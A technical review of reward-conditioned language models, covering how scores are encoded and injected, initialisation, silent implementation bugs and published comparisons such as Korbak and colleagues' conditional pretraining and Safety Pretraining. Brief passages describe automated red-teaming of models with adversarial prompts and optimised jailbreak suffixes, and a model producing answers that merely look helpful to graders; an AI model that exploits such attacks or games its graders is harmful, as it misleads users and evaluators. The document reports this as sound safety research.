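Raising the requested score from 1 to 2 turns the vector by 18.4°. Raising it from 5 to 10 turns the vector by only 5.6°, and any further increase can add at most another 5.7°. The next layer therefore receives increasingly similar inputs as the requested score grows. This follows from the architecture and isn't a measured result for reward-conditioned language models.

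The example resembles a new linear layer before training. With standard settings, $w$ and $b$ start with about equal length, and two random vectors with 1,024 entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. Training can then change both the lengths and the angle between them.

Research on other kinds of numerical input supports the derivation. Golkar and colleagues represent a number $x$ by multiplying a learned vector by $x$, then adding a position vector, which corresponds to $b$. They show that normalisation turns $x$ into $x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$ along the learned direction, which is the cosine of the angle in the table's middle column. The trained models approximately followed this curve. Because the curve flattens, Golkar and colleagues rescaled all their numbers to lie between −5 and 5. Kreitner and colleagues criticise the method for this limited range.

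*NuTime* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2023) analyses the map $e = rw + b$ followed by normalisation, for measurements such as temperature and altitude. It finds that the output stops carrying information about the number when the number is much larger or much smaller than a scale set by the bias. *NuTime* therefore runs nine such maps in parallel, each with the bias multiplied by a different factor from 0.0001 to 10,000, and blends the results. Reward scores rarely need this, since the developer can put them on a convenient scale beforehand.

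The scale of the scores still matters. Suppose a reward model's raw scores all lie near 50. With the simple $w$ and $b$ above, the vectors for 49 and 51 differ in direction by about 0.05°. If the developer subtracts 50 first, the scores become −1 and 1, and the vectors differ in direction by 90°.

With a shorter $w$, the flattening starts at higher scores, as the last column shows, so an extreme request is easier to distinguish from a more moderate one. But an extreme request can then produce a direction that the later layers never received in training. If the training scores ran from 0 to 2.5, for example, the angles in training ran from 90° to about 76°. A request for a score of 10 gives 45°, and nothing guarantees that the model will respond sensibly to it.

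Later layers may not repair this. In most current designs, each layer takes a normalised copy of the vector and adds its result to the original. Golkar and colleagues note that the number remains recoverable in principle because the layers keep the original. But when $e$ is very long, the additions are small compared with it, so the normalised copy still points almost along $w$.

Kreitner and colleagues observe that an encoding made of matched sines and cosines avoids the flattening, because each pair has the same length whatever the number. But sines and cosines repeat, so a score outside the training range can get the same encoding as one inside it. With a single period of 10, for example, a request of 11 would be identical to a request of 1. Adding longer periods makes the encoding repeat less often. The simplest safeguard is to limit requests to the range of the training scores.

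### Where to put the score

Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so a score can change how the model processes the prompt only if it comes before the prompt. Hu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues put the score between the prompt and the response, where it can affect only the response. Every response token can attend to the score in either place.

In the second arrangement, the model's internal results for the prompt don't depend on the score, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for several requests. For a 2,000-token document and ten requested scores, this avoids processing 18,000 tokens.

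When each assistant reply in a conversation has its own score, a vector goes before each reply. During training, every vector matches the score of the reply after it, but during use it may not. Suppose the user requests a score of 2 and the model writes a reply that the reward model would rate −0.5. If the 2 stays in the conversation, a poor reply is labelled as a good one, and the model may continue in the same style. Replacing the 2 with −0.5 corrects the label but requires running the reward model during the conversation.

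Decision Transformer can update its requested return after every action, because the environment provides a reward each time. Hugging Face's example code divides these rewards by the same constant as the returns used in training, so that both are on the same scale.

For scores on single sentences, as in Korbak and colleagues' pretraining, reward tokens are the most convenient choice. They are in the vocabulary, so the model can generate one at the end of a sentence, and the program can replace a "bad" token with a "good" one. The model can't generate a vector computed from a number, so the program would have to detect the end of each sentence, interrupt generation and insert the vector. Scoring every sentence also lengthens the text. If sentences average 15 tokens, one extra position per sentence adds about 7%, while a score written as three tokens adds 20%.

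With several reward models, the linear map can take all the scores together, or each score can have its own vector. Some examples may lack a score. If the scores are standardised, filling the gap with 0 is a mistake because 0 then means "average". *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which describes a reward model that produces scores by gradually removing noise, handles missing scores with a mask that marks which scores each example has. A linear layer then maps the scores and the mask together to the transformer's width. A reward-conditioned language model could use the same input.

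### Starting values for the new vectors

Before training, the pretrained model has never processed the new vector. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an indirect reason to initialise it close to familiar vectors. The paper feeds mixtures of token embeddings into a reward model and warns that the scores are reliable only when the mixture is close to a real token's embedding. A language model's behaviour may also degrade when an input vector is far from any real token's embedding.

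A cautious choice is to initialize $b$ to the average token embedding, rescaled to a typical length, and to make $w$ very small. All scores then start with nearly the same vector, which looks like an ordinary token embedding, and training separates them. *Diffusion Reward Models* similarly initializes the layers that bring extra information into its network close to zero, so the network at first passes its input through almost unchanged.

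Setting $w$ to zero also works, because the training signal for $w$ is the signal for $e$ times the score, which is usually not zero. Setting both $w$ and $b$ to zero is riskier. A zero vector has no direction, so after normalisation the first tiny update determines its direction. GPT-2 avoids this problem because it adds a position vector before normalising. The default starting values in PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, are too large. For a layer with one input, PyTorch draws every entry of $w$ and $b$ from between −1 and 1, which makes the score vector several times longer than a typical GPT-2 token embedding.

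New reward tokens can also start from the average embedding, or from the embeddings of related words such as "good" and "bad". Tokens that start identical will separate during training because they precede different text. But many parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods freeze the embedding table, so identical reward tokens stay identical and the model can't learn anything from them.

### Common faults and their symptoms

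Mistakes in this code often produce no error message. The model still trains and writes fluent text, but the requested score has no effect or the text is subtly wrong.

| Fault | Symptom |
|---|---|
| The attention mask has a 0 at the score's position | Every requested score gives exactly the same probabilities |
| The extra empty label is at the end of the list instead of the front | The loss stays high and the generated text skips words, because the model learns to predict the token after next |
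| The labels are one place too late | The loss falls almost to zero and the model repeats its last token, because it learns to copy |
| The position numbers count padding on the left | The same prompt gets different answers depending on the other prompts in its batch |
| The program shortens long inputs by cutting from the front | The score works on short prompts and has no effect on long ones |
| The user requests raw scores from a model trained on standardised ones | Almost all high requests give similar text |
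| The program saves the language model but not the new linear layer | The score works during training and stops working once the program reloads the model |

Adding the score can also make a text too long for the model. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 positions, so a training text of exactly 1,024 tokens no longer fits once the score is in front of it. This produces an error, but only when training reaches such a text, which can take hours.

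A quick way to test whether the model uses the score is to compute the probability of one response to one prompt under two different requested scores. If the two probabilities are identical, the score isn't affecting the model's predictions. If they differ, the developer can shuffle the scores among held-out responses and measure the loss again. If the loss doesn't rise, the score is affecting the predictions without improving them, and the problem could just as well be in the labels as in the code.

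## Putting the score into hidden layers or weights

A score in the input occupies one position, or a few if written as digits, and the model has to use attention to carry it from there to every token of the response. A developer can instead add the score to every token's embedding, or use it to give each layer extra keys and values, scale and shift the network's activations, or change its weights. Most research on these methods conditions the model on something other than a reward score, so the evidence for using them with reward scores is indirect.

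### Why a single score token might fade

In an attention layer, each position compares its query with the keys of the positions so far. It then averages the values at those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. Suppose the score sits at one position, $n$ other positions all match the query equally well, and the score matches better by an amount $s$. The score's share of the attention is then

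$$\alpha = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}.$$

With $s = 0$, the share is 2% when there are 49 other tokens and 0.05% when there are 1,999. For the share to stay at 2% in the longer text, $s$ must be about 3.7.

A model can learn this, because training can make the score's key match almost any query. The response itself also carries some of the signal, so if the first paragraphs are good, the model can continue in the same style without attending to the score again. Fading is therefore plausible but not inevitable.

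A signal added at every position doesn't compete for attention, so it reaches token 2,000 as directly as token 2, though the model could still learn to ignore it. There seems to be no published measurement of whether a reward score's effect fades over a long response, whether the score is supplied as an input token or in another way. One could compute how much each token's log-probability changes between a low and a high requested score, and plot the change against position. A decline may occur because the model attends less to the score or because the earlier text has made the score redundant. Running the same responses through models that receive the score in different ways would help separate these explanations.

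### Adding the score to every embedding

The smallest change is to take the linear map from the input method and add its output to every token's embedding:

$$e_i' = e_i + r\,w + b.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$, usually together with the language model. The sequence doesn't get longer, and generation needs only one vector addition per token.

The drawback is that the word and the score share a vector. If a typical embedding has length 1 and $w$ has length 0.1, a score of 1 shifts the embedding slightly, but a score of 10 adds a vector as long as the embedding itself. Normalisation then removes the vector's overall length, so requesting an extreme score can make the vectors for different words too similar. A separate score token leaves the word embeddings unchanged.

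Sun and Lai (2020), in *Conditioned Natural Language Generation using only Unconditioned Language Model*, tried something close to this on GPT-2 without further training. They added the embeddings of words such as "positive" or "military" to every input embedding, with a weight of 0.04 per word, and rescaled the result. They also added the words' keys and values to those in the attention layers. They report that these additions greatly increased perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a second language model. Perplexity averaged 21.5 with all their methods combined, against 12.5 for an earlier technique that steers GPT-2 with a word list.

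Sun and Lai also had to weaken the attention signal as the text grew, because the model's output otherwise tended to degenerate, for example into repetition. A constant signal can evidently be too strong as well as too weak, although a model trained with one might learn to handle it.

### Extra keys and values at each layer

Prefix tuning gives each attention layer additional keys and values that no token produced. *Prefix* can also mean a soft prompt, but the soft prompts of Xu and colleagues enter only at the input. *On Conditional and Compositional Language Model Differentiable Prompting* (2023) writes the attention output as a mixture and lets the extra keys and values depend on a supplied condition, which in that work is text. With a score as the condition, the output at position $t$ is

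$$\alpha_t\,\text{Attn}\big(q_t, P_K(r), P_V(r)\big) + (1-\alpha_t)\,\text{Attn}(q_t, K, V).$$

Here $q_t$ is the query, $K$ and $V$ are the ordinary keys and values, and $P_K(r)$ and $P_V(r)$ are extra keys and values computed from the score $r$. Training adjusts the functions $P_K$ and $P_V$, and the language model can stay frozen. During generation, a one-position prefix uses as much attention computation and memory as one more input token.

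The weight $\alpha_t$ is the prefix's share of the attention, so it can shrink as the text gets longer, just as a score token's share can. A score token also has a key and a value at every layer, but the language model computes them from the token, whereas prefix tuning learns them separately for each layer. Learning them separately gives training more freedom to make the score stand out, but being present at every layer doesn't by itself prevent fading. A longer prefix helps somewhat. If the query matches every key equally, 20 prefix positions get about 1% of the attention beside 2,000 other tokens, though 20 input tokens would get the same.

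Extra keys and values can also badly disrupt a model that wasn't trained with them. Sun and Lai stored the keys and values of a sentence describing the desired text, removed the sentence itself and restarted the position numbers from 0. GPT-2 then wrote unrecognisable text.

### Scaling and shifting activations

Feature-wise modulation changes the vector $h$ that a layer passes on:

$$h' = \gamma(r)\odot h + \beta(r),$$

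where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If $h = (2, -1)$ and a score of 1.4 gives $\gamma = (1.5, 1)$ and $\beta = (0, 0.3)$, the result is $(3, -0.7)$. The shift is the same wherever it applies, while the scaling depends on what is already there. A $\gamma$ near zero switches a feature off, and a large one amplifies it only in places where it is active.

Training can adjust the functions $\gamma$ and $\beta$ alone or together with the rest of the model. Starting with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ for every score leaves the pretrained model unchanged at first. The program computes both vectors once per request, then does one multiplication and one addition per entry for each token in each modulated layer. The modulation should come after normalisation, because normalising afterwards would cancel any scaling that all entries share.

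Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use this formula in a reward model for a robot arm. Two small networks turn an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" into $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which modulate a description of the robot and its surroundings. They describe this as more structured and efficient than joining the instruction to the description. That is a reason to try the formula in a language model, though a language model is very different from a reward model that uses 19 numbers to describe the robot's surroundings.

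*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) does modulate a language model, and multiplies its parameters instead of its activations:

$$\theta' = \theta\odot\tau.$$

A second network computes $\tau$ from a few pairs of responses that show what a user prefers, not from a score. The two forms of modulation are closely related. If a layer multiplies $h'$ by a weight matrix $W$, then

$$W(\gamma\odot h+\beta) = \big(W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\big)h + W\beta,$$

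so scaling the activations has the same effect as scaling the columns of the next weight matrix.

### Changing low-rank weight updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, made from a few pairs of vectors. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, make part of this correction depend on preference weights that the user supplies:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top + s\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_j\,u_{k+j}v_{k+j}^\top.$$

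$W_0$ is the frozen matrix and $\lambda_j$ is the user's weight for quality $j$. Training adjusts the vectors $u$ and $v$, the numbers $\sigma_i$ and a scale $s$ for each matrix. Only the second sum depends on the user's weights. Each training step draws random preference weights and optimises the objective they define.

Reward conditioning could replace the $\lambda_j$ with scores and train on scored text. With a single score $r$, every matrix then moves along a fixed direction in proportion to $r$. Requesting a score four times as high as any in training produces a weight change four times as large as any in training. Because the change doesn't level off at high scores, developers should limit the requested score here too.

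The program can add the correction to $W_0$ before generation, so generating each token takes no extra computation. But then it can't process requests for different scores in the same batch. Keeping the correction separate allows this with little extra computation. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, nine pairs of vectors add about 0.4% to the multiplications for that matrix.

The sizes below are for a language model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, with one score and linear maps throughout. In the low-rank row, each of four square matrices per layer has one pair of vectors.

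| Where the score enters | New parameters | Extra cost per generated token | Reaches every position without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input token | 8,192 | One more position to attend to | No |
| Every embedding | 8,192 | One vector addition | Yes |
| One extra key and value per layer | 524,288 | One more position to attend to | No |
| Scale and shift at each layer | 524,288 | One scaling and one addition per layer | Yes |
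| Low-rank weight updates | About 1.05 million | None if merged beforehand | Yes |

With the three methods marked "Yes", the program can't reuse its results for the prompt across requests unless it starts applying the score at the first response token.

### What the experiments compared

Zhong and colleagues mainly compared Panacea with Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per quality and averages their parameters. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region covered by the trade-offs that a method achieves. When they used reinforcement learning to train a Llama 1 model for helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea scored 915 and Rewarded Soups 517. With direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model and was scored on a different scale, the results were nearly equal, at 0.322 for Panacea and 0.319 for Rewarded Soups. Panacea also beat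 a set of 11 models, each trained for a different weighting. These are good results for a single adjustable model, but they don't show how well a token in the input would have worked.

In ablations, replacing the learned scale $s$ with any fixed value from 1 to 0.00001 made the results much worse. The other singular values $\sigma_i$ were commonly between 0.01 and 0.00001, so an unscaled preference weight of 0.5 would have dominated them. Adapting only the last 10 layers also gave worse results, while adapting only the first 10 worked about as well as adapting all of them. A reward score probably also needs to enter early, so that later layers can use it.

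*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) also conditions on preference weights, injecting them into the attention layers. An earlier version, *Conditioned Language Policy*, describes the benefit as being able to trade off conflicting rewards at generation with one model, instead of training and maintaining several. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) continues the work on adjustable low-rank updates.

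A supplied setting can also control a model's sensitivity to risk rather than the trade-off between rewards. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts earlier conditioning methods to do this with a single language model. A risk setting is not a rating of existing text either. No published study seems to put reward-model scores into a language model's hidden layers and compare the result with using an input token.

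*MIRO* uses seven reward scores, but it joins their embeddings to the caption's tokens, so it is an image-model version of the input method. It also can't show whether the scores' influence fades during generation, because the network receives the scores again at each step of producing an image.

Its results do show that conditioning on scores can work well outside language. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and arrangements, MIRO scored 57, compared with 52 for the same model without score conditioning. A model conditioned only on an aesthetic score scored 33, although its images had a higher aesthetic rating. Several models conditioned on other single scores matched MIRO on GenEval, so that gain didn't require seven rewards, but their images rated much lower for aesthetics.

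When MIRO produces an image, it combines predictions for a high target $s^+$ and a low target $s^-$:

$$(1+\omega)\,v(s^+) - \omega\,v(s^-),$$

where $v$ is the network's prediction and $\omega$ sets how strongly to move away from the low target. In a version trained partly on synthetic captions, asking for the maximum on every reward gave a GenEval score of 68. Lowering only the aesthetic target to 0.625 of the maximum raised it to 75, while the aesthetic rating fell from 6.28 to 5.24.

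*How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), by some of the same researchers, tested the method using only ImageNet images. The GenEval score again rose by 5 points, but the method helped less overall than in the original experiments, and less than CutMix, an image-mixing technique, did alone.

### Passing on the reward model's hidden vector

A conventional reward model computes its score from a hidden vector $h$ at the last token:

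$$r = a\cdot h + c.$$

If $h$ has 4,096 entries, the score measures its position along one direction and discards the other 4,095. A correct but rude answer and a polite but wrong one might both score 0.5 while having quite different hidden vectors. A language model could learn to distinguish them if it received $h$ through a learned matrix that maps it to the right width.

The reward model computes $h$ after processing the whole response, so besides quality, the extra information in $h$ may reflect the response's topic, length and even particular words. During training, the language model could use these clues to predict the response and learn little about what makes it good.

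At generation, a user can request a score of 2 because scores lie on an ordered scale. But the user can't compute $h$ because there is no response yet, and 4,096 values chosen by hand would almost certainly not resemble any vector from training. Moving an existing vector along $a$ until its score reaches 2 gives the right score, but the resulting vector may be one that no real text would produce.

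One solution is to average the vectors of good examples and use the result as the goal. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) do this in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*. They train a reward model so that its hidden vectors partway through a preferred response resemble those from later in preferred responses and differ from those in rejected ones. To steer a Llama 3 model, they average the vectors of 20 examples rated highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity.

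The method is a form of guided decoding. The program generates several candidate continuations and ranks them by how closely their reward-model vectors match the goal vector. The goal vector never enters the language model, so the work doesn't test whether a language model can use such a vector as input. Scale AI, where the work was done, nevertheless describes the method in a post as continuous feedback to the language model during generation.

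The experiments show that the vectors contain useful information before a response is complete. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Nath and colleagues sampled 50 solutions per problem and discarded those whose similarity to a goal vector fell below zero. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 55.6% to 59.6%. However, the similarities correlate with the reward model's ordinary scores for unfinished solutions, so a single score may contain some of the same information.

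In the steering test, GPT-4 judged the guided responses more helpful 54.8% of the time, against 45.2% for the baseline. The baseline was fine-tuned on the same examples, of which there were only 20.

Another problem is that a language model trained on individual vectors would never have received an input like the average vector. With a linear output layer, the average vector's score is exactly the average of the 20 scores, but the vector lacks the details of any one response. Training the language model on averages over groups of similar responses might fix this mismatch, and would also make it harder for the model to recover the wording of a particular response from the vector.

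## Training on a fixed collection of scored text

The simplest way to train a reward-conditioned model uses only text that already exists:

1. Score every piece of text once and turn the scores into labels.
2. Put each label in front of its text, but leave the label out of some examples.
3. Train with the ordinary next-token loss.
4. At generation, put a high label in front of the prompt.

The developer needs only a rater and standard training code. Rating usually takes much less computation than training. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 operations per parameter for reading a token and 6 for training on it. A reward model as large as the language model would therefore add a third to the computation for one training pass through the text, and one a tenth of the size would add about 3%.

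The language model can also learn to predict the labels. Korbak and colleagues included their "good" and "bad" tokens in the loss, so their model learned to estimate, from the text so far, whether the next sentence would be good. Cui and colleagues did the same in pretraining, but in fine-tuning they put the label in the system message, which they excluded from the loss.

### Leaving the score out of some examples

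If every training example has a label, a prompt without one is an unfamiliar input. Leaving the label off some examples fixes this and gives the developer the base distribution to compare against.

Without a label, the model has to infer the quality of the text from the context:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, s),$$

where $s$ runs over the possible labels. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use this sum to explain what happens when a model can't see which website its text comes from. A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt raise the model's estimate that the source is Reddit, and it starts to write like Reddit. Quality works the same way. After buggy code, the model expects more buggy code. Supplying $s$ removes the guess $p(s \mid x)$ from the prediction.

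Korbak and colleagues left only 1% of sentences unlabelled. Google left a much larger share unlabelled when training PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google's technical report describes good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. This seems to be the clearest published case of a frontier developer using the method.

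When Cui and colleagues trained a model from scratch, they labelled only a subset of maths and code documents. They also continued training an existing model on labelled maths or code, and it did about as well on unlabelled prompts as a model with ordinary training. But the existing model had already been trained on 95 billion unlabelled tokens, so unlabelled prompts were not new to it.

### Labelling bad text or deleting it

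In theory, deleting the bad text should work just as well as labelling it. A perfect model of the labelled collection gives $p(y \mid x, \text{good})$, the distribution of good responses to $x$, and so does a perfect model of the good responses alone. With unlimited data, the labelled bad examples would therefore add nothing.

Real collections are limited, and a model can still use a rude comment to learn grammar and facts that are useful for writing a polite one. Bad text also provides context. If a forum thread contains an insult followed by a calm reply, sentence labels let the model learn how a good sentence can follow a bad one. Deleting the whole thread would remove that example, which matters because a user may well start with an insult when the model is generating text.

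Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that deleting unsafe text can make a model less safe. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on unfiltered web text and 43.8% for one pretrained only on text with the safest rating. Maini and colleagues think the second model had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that safe-only pretraining produced the least safe of the four base models they compared. The two papers share most of their authors and nearly the same set-up, so this isn't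 an independent replication. Neither result compares deletion with labelling alone.

Deletion makes more sense for knowledge the model shouldn't have at all, because the model still learns the contents of text labelled "bad". Castillo and colleagues cite O'Brien and colleagues, who removed dual-use knowledge from pretraining data to make the model harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes.

### Five objectives on three tasks

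Korbak and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question in 2023. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. The tasks were to avoid toxic text, personal information and violations of the Python style guide, with the raters and thresholds described earlier. They compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that use the scores:

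| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Trains on it after a "bad" token | No rival was better on both score and capability in any task |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest | Best Python style, but the largest capability loss on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of its tokens | Large improvement on toxicity, small on the other tasks |
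| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight in the loss, in proportion to $e^{R/\beta}$ | Small improvement and a clear capability loss |
| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, but subtracts the model's own prediction of the score first | Small improvement and a clear capability loss |

In the table, $R$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how much it matters. Conditional training is the paper's name for reward conditioning.

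To test a conditionally trained model, Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples, each starting with the "good" token. The model could also generate the tokens itself, so it might have produced a "bad" token after a few sentences and continued with bad text. To prevent this, they set the probability of both tokens to zero in the toxicity and personal-information tests. In the Python test, they blocked only "bad", let the model put a "good" token before each new line, and deleted those tokens afterwards.

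The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011, a factor of about 13. Korbak and colleagues describe the reductions across tasks as up to an order of magnitude, and the scores were still falling when training ended. However, the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the samples, so toxic text that it misses would have been labelled "good" in training and counted as clean in the test.

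The effect on capability depended on the task. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it came closer to ordinary pretraining than any other objective did. GLUE involves further training and no text generation, so this suggests that the model learned from the bad text as well as the good. On HumanEval, a test of writing working code, all the alternatives to ordinary pretraining reduced performance more. Conditional training was no longer the best of them, and only filtering caught up with ordinary pretraining, which it did when each model had 100 attempts per problem. The conditionally trained models also used a slightly less varied vocabulary.

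### Adversarial prompts

Korbak and colleagues then tested the models against an automated attacker. They used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, to write prompts likely to produce, say, an offensive reply. They scored the target model's replies, gave InstructGPT some of the most effective prompts as examples, and repeated this for ten rounds.

Even after ten rounds of attack, the conditionally trained model's replies scored up to ten times better than the ordinary model's on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust objective on toxicity but the least robust on personal information, so its success on one task is little evidence of success on another. No objective stopped the attacker, and the replies kept getting worse from round to round with no clear plateau.

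### Labels from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues found that using labelled text throughout pretraining worked better than adding the labels only in fine-tuning, which could save effort. They took ordinary models halfway or nine tenths of the way through training and used labelled text for the rest. On personal information, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the last half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. The gap was larger under attack, where the fully labelled model took ten rounds of adversarial prompts to do as badly as a fine-tuned one did after one.

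Some of the gap may come from adding new tokens to a trained model. Korbak and colleagues initialized the embeddings of the "good" and "bad" tokens to the average of the existing embeddings plus a little noise, the cautious starting point described earlier. Both alignment and capability still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. The shorter fine-tuning run was about 300 million tokens long, so a similar drop would have lasted about a third of the run.

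In a post about the paper, Korbak and colleagues propose the "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but say they don't have strong evidence for it. The experiment can't show whether the hypothesis is true, because the models that got labels earlier also got more of them. A model with labels throughout training saw about ten times as much labelled text as one with labels for only the last tenth.

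Korbak and colleagues also left RLHF out of the comparison because their attempts at reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave worse results than supervised fine-tuning. They expect labelled pretraining to need more data than RLHF to produce a usable assistant, and suggest using it to reduce the amount of RLHF needed afterwards.

### Fine-tuning against PPO

Hu and colleagues made the comparison with reinforcement learning later in 2023, using the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier and about 100,000 scored examples. The model had already learned to follow instructions. The rivals were filtering, reward-weighted regression and PPO, which used the prompts from the same examples but generated its own responses. GPT-4 then graded the answers to 160 prompts from 1 to 10:

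| Method | Average GPT-4 grade | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the prompt | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |
| Instruction-following model, no further training | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.62 | 64 |

Human graders also put reward-weighted regression last, but they placed filtering above the starting model. PPO led slightly on one of the two sets of prompts and reward conditioning on the other, so the results don't show that either is better. PPO used much more compute than reward conditioning, though Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't fully optimised their PPO system for speed.

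Reward-weighted regression did badly here partly because of its settings. With $\beta = 5$ and most scores between −2.5 and 2.5, the weights run from about 0.6 to 1.6. The examples included rejected responses from preference data, so the model trained on bad answers at more than a third of the weight given to the best ones, and nothing in the input marked them as bad. Reward conditioning trained on the same answers at full weight, but its input included their scores.

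Neither the human graders nor GPT-4 had to check facts, and the human graders judged only richness of content, clarity and friendliness. One question was how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The reward-conditioned model answered 200 million and cited a report by the International Telecommunication Union. The PPO model answered 70 billion a day, which is about 49 million a minute. GPT-4 gave the PPO model's answer a 7 and the reward-conditioned model's a 9, mentioning the report as a point in its favour. These grades show that the method can produce answers that look helpful, which is also what the reward model had learned to score.

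Hu and colleagues standardised the scores across the whole collection rather than within each prompt, so prompt offsets could have distorted the labels. The method still worked, perhaps because many low-scoring answers were bad by any standard.

### Several attributes at once

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the single score with ratings for attributes such as quality, helpfulness and humour. A developer first trains an attribute prediction model on human ratings and uses it to label a collection of prompts and responses, then trains the language model to write each response given the prompt and the ratings. The developer can also fine-tune the model on its own responses as a last stage. Quark does this in repeated rounds.

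*HelpSteer* (2023) applied this to Llama 2 70B, with a 13-billion-parameter model as the attribute predictor. The predictor produces nine ratings, with human labels on a scale from 0 to 4. Training covered about 100,000 examples, counting repeats, in just under two passes, so the collection held somewhat more than 50,000. Nine ratings with five levels each make almost two million combinations. If a user specifies all nine, that exact combination was probably not in the training data, and the model has to generalize from similar ones.

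It may also fail to deliver what the user requests. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original training does nothing explicit to make the responses match the requested ratings. Its remedy, SteerLM 2.0, starts from Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x),$$

where $a$ stands for the ratings. The attribute predictor supplies the first factor, so a developer can estimate how probable each response ought to be for the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses from the original SteerLM model and trains the new model to bring its probabilities closer to these estimates. This gives up some of the simplicity of training on a fixed collection.

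*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found a different problem in dialogue, where its version of SteerLM moved far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity. By contrast, a model conditioned on written feedback stayed about as close to its starting model as one trained with direct preference optimisation. The paper's reimplementation of SteerLM differs from Dong and colleagues' original in both labelling and training, so the original may not have this problem.

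### Safety tags in pretraining

Maini and colleagues used labels in pretraining again in 2025, with 600 billion tokens, many more than Korbak and colleagues used. They inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random places in harmful text, at a rate of 5% of the text's length, and never in safe text. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

The program then uses the tag as a warning during generation, in a procedure Maini and colleagues call Safe Beam Search, or SafeBeam. It keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, computes the probability that the tag would be the next token after each one. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the most fluent of the rest. The user never requests a tag. The method depends on the model's ability to predict the tag, so it would fail if the tag were left out of the loss.

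Maini and colleagues combined the tag with other changes to the data. Adding rewritten versions of unsafe text, examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered the attack success rate after maths fine-tuning to 20.0%. Adding the tag and SafeBeam as well lowered it to about 8%. When they used the tag only in instruction tuning, after standard pretraining, the rate was about 30%. They take this as evidence that tags need to be in the pretraining data. However, the 8% model's pretraining data apparently also included the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, which could explain much of the gap between the two models.

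Sam and colleagues tested timing more directly by pretraining on safe text first and introducing the tags and rewritten data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was safest in most tests, as Korbak and colleagues' results would suggest. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag, starting at 20% or 60% usually produced safer models. Starting later also made SafeBeam more robust to suffixes that an algorithm had optimised to break the model's safety training.

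An early start therefore seems most useful when the program will use the tag. Models with a later start also saw less of the safety data, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues note that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

### Quality labels and finer descriptions

Other recent work uses labels to make models more capable. Cui and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, had a language model rate documents for qualities such as expertise, accuracy and educational value. They put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", in front of a document as ordinary text. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, with labels on only the maths and code subset, averaged 48.7 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for a model trained the ordinary way. On GSM8K, a set of school maths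 problems, the scores were 50.2 and 35.8.

Cui and colleagues tested the ordinary model with the same prefixes, so the gain doesn't come just from a better prompt. In continued training on maths and code, the labelled models reached the same performance with up to 2.8 times less compute, including the compute used for rating. In supervised fine-tuning, the average gains were only 0.8 to 1.7 points. They explain that fine-tuning data is already carefully selected, so there is less difference in quality for the labels to mark.

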